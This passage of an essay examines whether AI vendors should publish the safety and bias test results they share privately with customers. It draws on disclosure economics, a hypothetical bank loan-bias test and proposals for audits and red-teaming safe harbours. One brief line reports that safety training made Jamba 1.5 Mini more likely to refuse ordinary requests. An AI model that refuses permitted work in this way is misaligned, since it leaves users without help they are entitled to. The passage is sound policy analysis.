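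Another argument is that a customer can enforce a contract but not a model card. This would be more convincing if vendors' standard contracts made promises about their models, but Cohere's make almost none. A large bank can negotiate better terms, but a small firm can't, so the public card may be the only statement it has from the vendor about the model's behaviour.

Finally, public admissions raise legal risk. If a vendor disclosed that its model omits a test result from 3% of summaries, lawyers for people whose claims were wrongly refused could quote the figure. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that without legal protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone else.

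Requiring vendors to publish safety results could lead them to test less. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research, describes theoretical work in which sellers who must disclose what they find choose to find out less, such as a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. Similarly, an AI vendor could avoid having to publish a bias score by not measuring bias.

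The vendors' argument that publishing weaknesses exposes them to legal claims is the hardest of their arguments to answer, but secrecy may protect them less than they hope. Charnock and colleagues note that courts may be able to compel a company to disclose incident reports and similar documents once it has shared them. A test report sent to dozens of customers could therefore reach a claimant's lawyer anyway. Publishing a weakness can also help the vendor, because a customer who was clearly warned will find it harder to blame the vendor.

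### The case against

People affected by a customer's decisions, such as the health insurer's claimant, can't see the private documents. The vendor can correctly reply that the insurer made the decision and owes her the explanation, and that an average score can't show whether the summary of her own file was wrong. But a published omission rate would give her a reason to ask for that summary, which she otherwise wouldn't know to do.

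Secrecy also keeps customers from comparing a vendor's answers. If a vendor told one bank that it tests every release for prompt injection and told another that it tests only major releases, neither bank would notice the discrepancy. The answers might differ because the banks bought different products or worded their questions differently, but only someone who saw both could check.

Researchers can't check the claims in safety documents that companies keep private. Even published claims are hard to verify. Overlap between training data and tests can inflate scores, and Wan and colleagues found that no company in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed the extent of this overlap. Cohere and AI21 Labs can answer that anyone may download Command A+ or Jamba and run new tests, which is a good reply for those models but not for North.

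One argument against keeping safety documents private is that small customers get less information. A vendor with 300 customers can't offer each of them an afternoon with its engineers, and it is reasonable for a bank that pays millions to get more attention than a firm that pays a few hundred dollars a month. But cost doesn't justify withholding documents, because once the vendor has written an answer for the bank, publishing it costs almost nothing.

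The last cost is that buyers repeat each other's work. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 200 buyers each spend 40 hours testing the same model:

- Together they spend 8,000 hours, more than four years of work for one person.
- If 30 of each buyer's 40 hours go on general tests, such as resistance to hidden instructions, 6,000 of those hours repeat the same work.
- If the vendor spent 200 hours on those general tests, including an outside check, and published the results, each buyer would need only 10 hours for its own files. The total would fall to 2,200 hours.

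The vendor's best reply is that buyers shouldn't rely on its tests, and that separate trials by 200 buyers are safer than one trial. They would be safer if somebody combined the results. Suppose each buyer tests the model on 300 files, and the model makes a certain serious error once in every 1,000. About 74% of the buyers will see no error (0.999^300), and most of the others will see just one, which they may dismiss as a fluke. Across all 60,000 files there would be about 60 errors, enough to show a pattern, but nobody sees it because each buyer keeps its results private.

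### Should buyers treat silence as bad news?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers with good products will publish their results, which makes buyers suspect the sellers who don't. By this theory, safety documents should not stay private for long.

Suppose five vendors' models omit a serious fact from 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of summaries, respectively. Each vendor knows its own rate and can prove it. If all five stay silent, buyers can only assume the average, 3%. The vendors at 1% and 2% lose business by being taken for average, so they publish. Buyers now know that the silent vendors have rates of 3% to 5%, an average of 4%, so the 3% vendor publishes too. The remaining average is then 4.5%, so the 4% vendor also publishes. Only the 5% vendor is still silent, and buyers can infer that it is the worst. Economists call this "unravelling". If it worked,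 governments would not need to require disclosure.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the theory, and several don't hold for language models.

Treating a vendor's silence as a sign of a bad score assumes that the vendor knows its own quality. It may never have measured, for example, how often its model omits a test result from a medical file. Its silence could then mean that it hasn't checked, which is also worrying but is not the same as a bad score.

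Enkrypt's training made Jamba 1.5 Mini much less likely to comply with harmful requests, but also more likely to refuse ordinary ones. Buyers would disagree about which version was better, so they can't rank the vendors from best to worst on a single scale of quality.

**Disclosure is free.** The vendor has to run the tests, and a careful buyer will want an outsider to confirm them.

**Sellers may withhold information for competitive reasons.** A study that Dranove and Jin describe found that only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, voluntarily disclosed their quality through a national body. Some had already given the body their figures but told it not to publish them under their names, so cost can't have been the main reason. The study concluded that the insurers were probably trying to differentiate themselves from competitors. Later work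 found that insurers that allowed publication were better on average, but the two groups overlapped, so an insurer's silence was only weak evidence that it was bad.

**Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.** *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 212 students in a laboratory. In each round, one student saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other then guessed the number. The first earned more when the guess was higher, and the second when it was more accurate.

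Students reported a 4 or a 5 almost every time, but a 2 only 41% of the time and a 1 6% of the time. The hidden numbers averaged about 1.6, but the guessers, though suspicious, guessed about 2.0 on average. Hiding a 2 was roughly as profitable as reporting it.

Before the United States required nutrition labels, many makers of fattier salad dressings didn't state the fat content. According to Dranove and Jin, the fattiest of these dressings lost significant sales once labels became mandatory, so shoppers can't have fully allowed for the chance that a dressing with no stated fat content was high in fat.

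Silence can also be a sign of quality. *Strategic disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2015) found that, among 240 MBA programmes, the top schools were the least likely to display their rankings and schools in the middle were the most likely. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites a similar finding for restaurants' hygiene ratings. A famous developer might likewise keep its safety documents private because it feels it has nothing to prove. This explanation is less plausible for a mid-ranking vendor, which has more to gain from standing out.

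Private disclosure also means that the customers with the most money to spend don't press vendors to publish. A bank that has read a vendor's safety results under an NDA has no reason to penalize the vendor for not publishing them. Researchers and loan applicants might well take the lack of public results as a bad sign, but they aren't the vendor's customers.

In the experiment, students' guesses did not improve when Jin and colleagues told them the average of the numbers others had reported, but did improve when they saw how often others had reported and hidden each number. Similar data on AI vendors would have to come from someone who knew the hidden results, such as an auditor or a regulator. The Transparency Index can't provide it because its researchers see only what companies disclose.

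### A bank's loan decisions

Suppose a bank uses a privately deployed model to read loan applications and recommend whether to accept them. An employee makes the final decision but usually follows the recommendation. The table shows what four people or organisations could find out about the model's bias.

| Who is asking | The vendor's bias tests | Tests of their own | Bias in this bank's loan decisions |
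|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | Unpublished results under an NDA, if the vendor has any and agrees to share them | Yes, on its own past applications | Yes, if it keeps records and looks |
| A small firm on the public API | Only what the vendor publishes | Yes, though the vendor's terms may require permission | No |
| An outside researcher | Only what the vendor publishes | Yes, if the weights are public, but not on a version trained further for the bank | No |
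| A refused applicant | Only what the vendor publishes, if she knows which model the bank uses | No | No, only the reasons for her own refusal |

The bank's best test is to run each past application through the model twice, changing only a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's name or district. Suppose the model recommends refusing 10% of applications from one district, and 12% of the same applications when the bank changes the address to a second district. For every 1,000 applicants from the second district, the model recommends refusing 120 people, about 20 of them because of where they live, and none of the 120 can tell whether their address was the reason.

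A good score on BOLD, the bias benchmark in Cohere's framework, is weak evidence about loan recommendations. Even if the vendor published all its tests, a loan applicant would know little about how the bank uses the model, because the bank chose the instructions, the data and the employee who checks the result.

The bank has the same reason as the vendor to keep quiet. Once it has measured the gap of two percentage points, the resulting document would help anyone suing it for discrimination. A bank that expects this may prefer not to run the test, like the drug company in Dranove and Jin's example.

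American lenders must give a refused applicant their reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Hall and colleagues describe growing calls for a "right to know" about automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act has partly written this right into law. But a truthful reason, such as "income too low for this loan", can leave out that the model would have accepted the same income from another district. Only the bank and its regulators can compare enough applications to discover that.

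### Remedies that keep some secrecy

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators. A public summary would resemble a SOC 3 report, the short public counterpart of a SOC 2 report. Salesforce's *SOC 3 Report* (2026) already covers its AI services, Einstein and Agentforce, but only their security, availability and confidentiality from September 2025 to January 2026.

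A one-page summary of a model's behaviour could give the version, date, tester, number of test cases and failure rate for each type of error. This would help the small firm most, since it has no other information. Simple public grades can work. Dranove and Jin report that after Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in 1998, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, largely because restaurants and people cooking at home became more careful.

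Vendors may improve what they disclose and neglect the rest. When the US government published some of its quality measures for nursing homes, the published measures did not improve significantly and the unpublished ones got worse. An auditor could reduce this problem by choosing the tests and changing some of them each year.

Charnock and colleagues go further, proposing that outside evaluators publish detailed reports on the largest developers' internal use of AI at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and remove sensitive details, but could not remove findings because they were unfavourable. The evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Cohere could adopt the same redaction rules for a single test report with each major release.

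These rules depend on how narrowly a company defines "sensitive". If the definition includes commercially sensitive information, as in a similar proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, a vendor could argue that a bad bias score is sensitive. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment took place. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would put the public in the same position as the students who guessed too high when their partner said nothing.

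The right to share findings with regulators has less direct support. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report dangerous abilities and incidents to governments but not to competitors, and leave out details such as the model's design and training data. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop suggested giving different audiences different levels of detail. Neither proposal is about customers. Charnock and colleagues offer more direct support by suggesting that contracts with evaluators preserve any whistleblowing rights.

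A bank could ask for a similar clause that lets it send its test results to any authority that supervises it, even if the authority has not asked. Cohere's resale agreement would not allow this unless the law required it. Of the four remedies, this one would probably help the refused applicant most, because a regulator that received results from several banks could see that the same model disadvantaged the same districts. It would also do vendors little harm, since regulators normally keep such reports confidential. But the public would learn nothing unless the regulator acted.

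The fourth remedy protects outside testers. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed it in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), after finding that companies' terms of service and their enforcement discourage honest safety tests. They ask developers to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith or suspend their accounts. They consider the access programmes that some companies run for researchers inadequate, partly because the companies control them.

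Vendors may fear that attackers will pose as researchers. Brundage and colleagues also support such protection, but only for testers who follow established good practice, and they want someone to remain liable for any harm. A promise with those conditions would remove much of the doubt that Cohere's ban on benchmarking its hosted service creates. It would not give anyone access to a product they can't already use, so a researcher would still need a bank's permission to test North on the bank's own servers.
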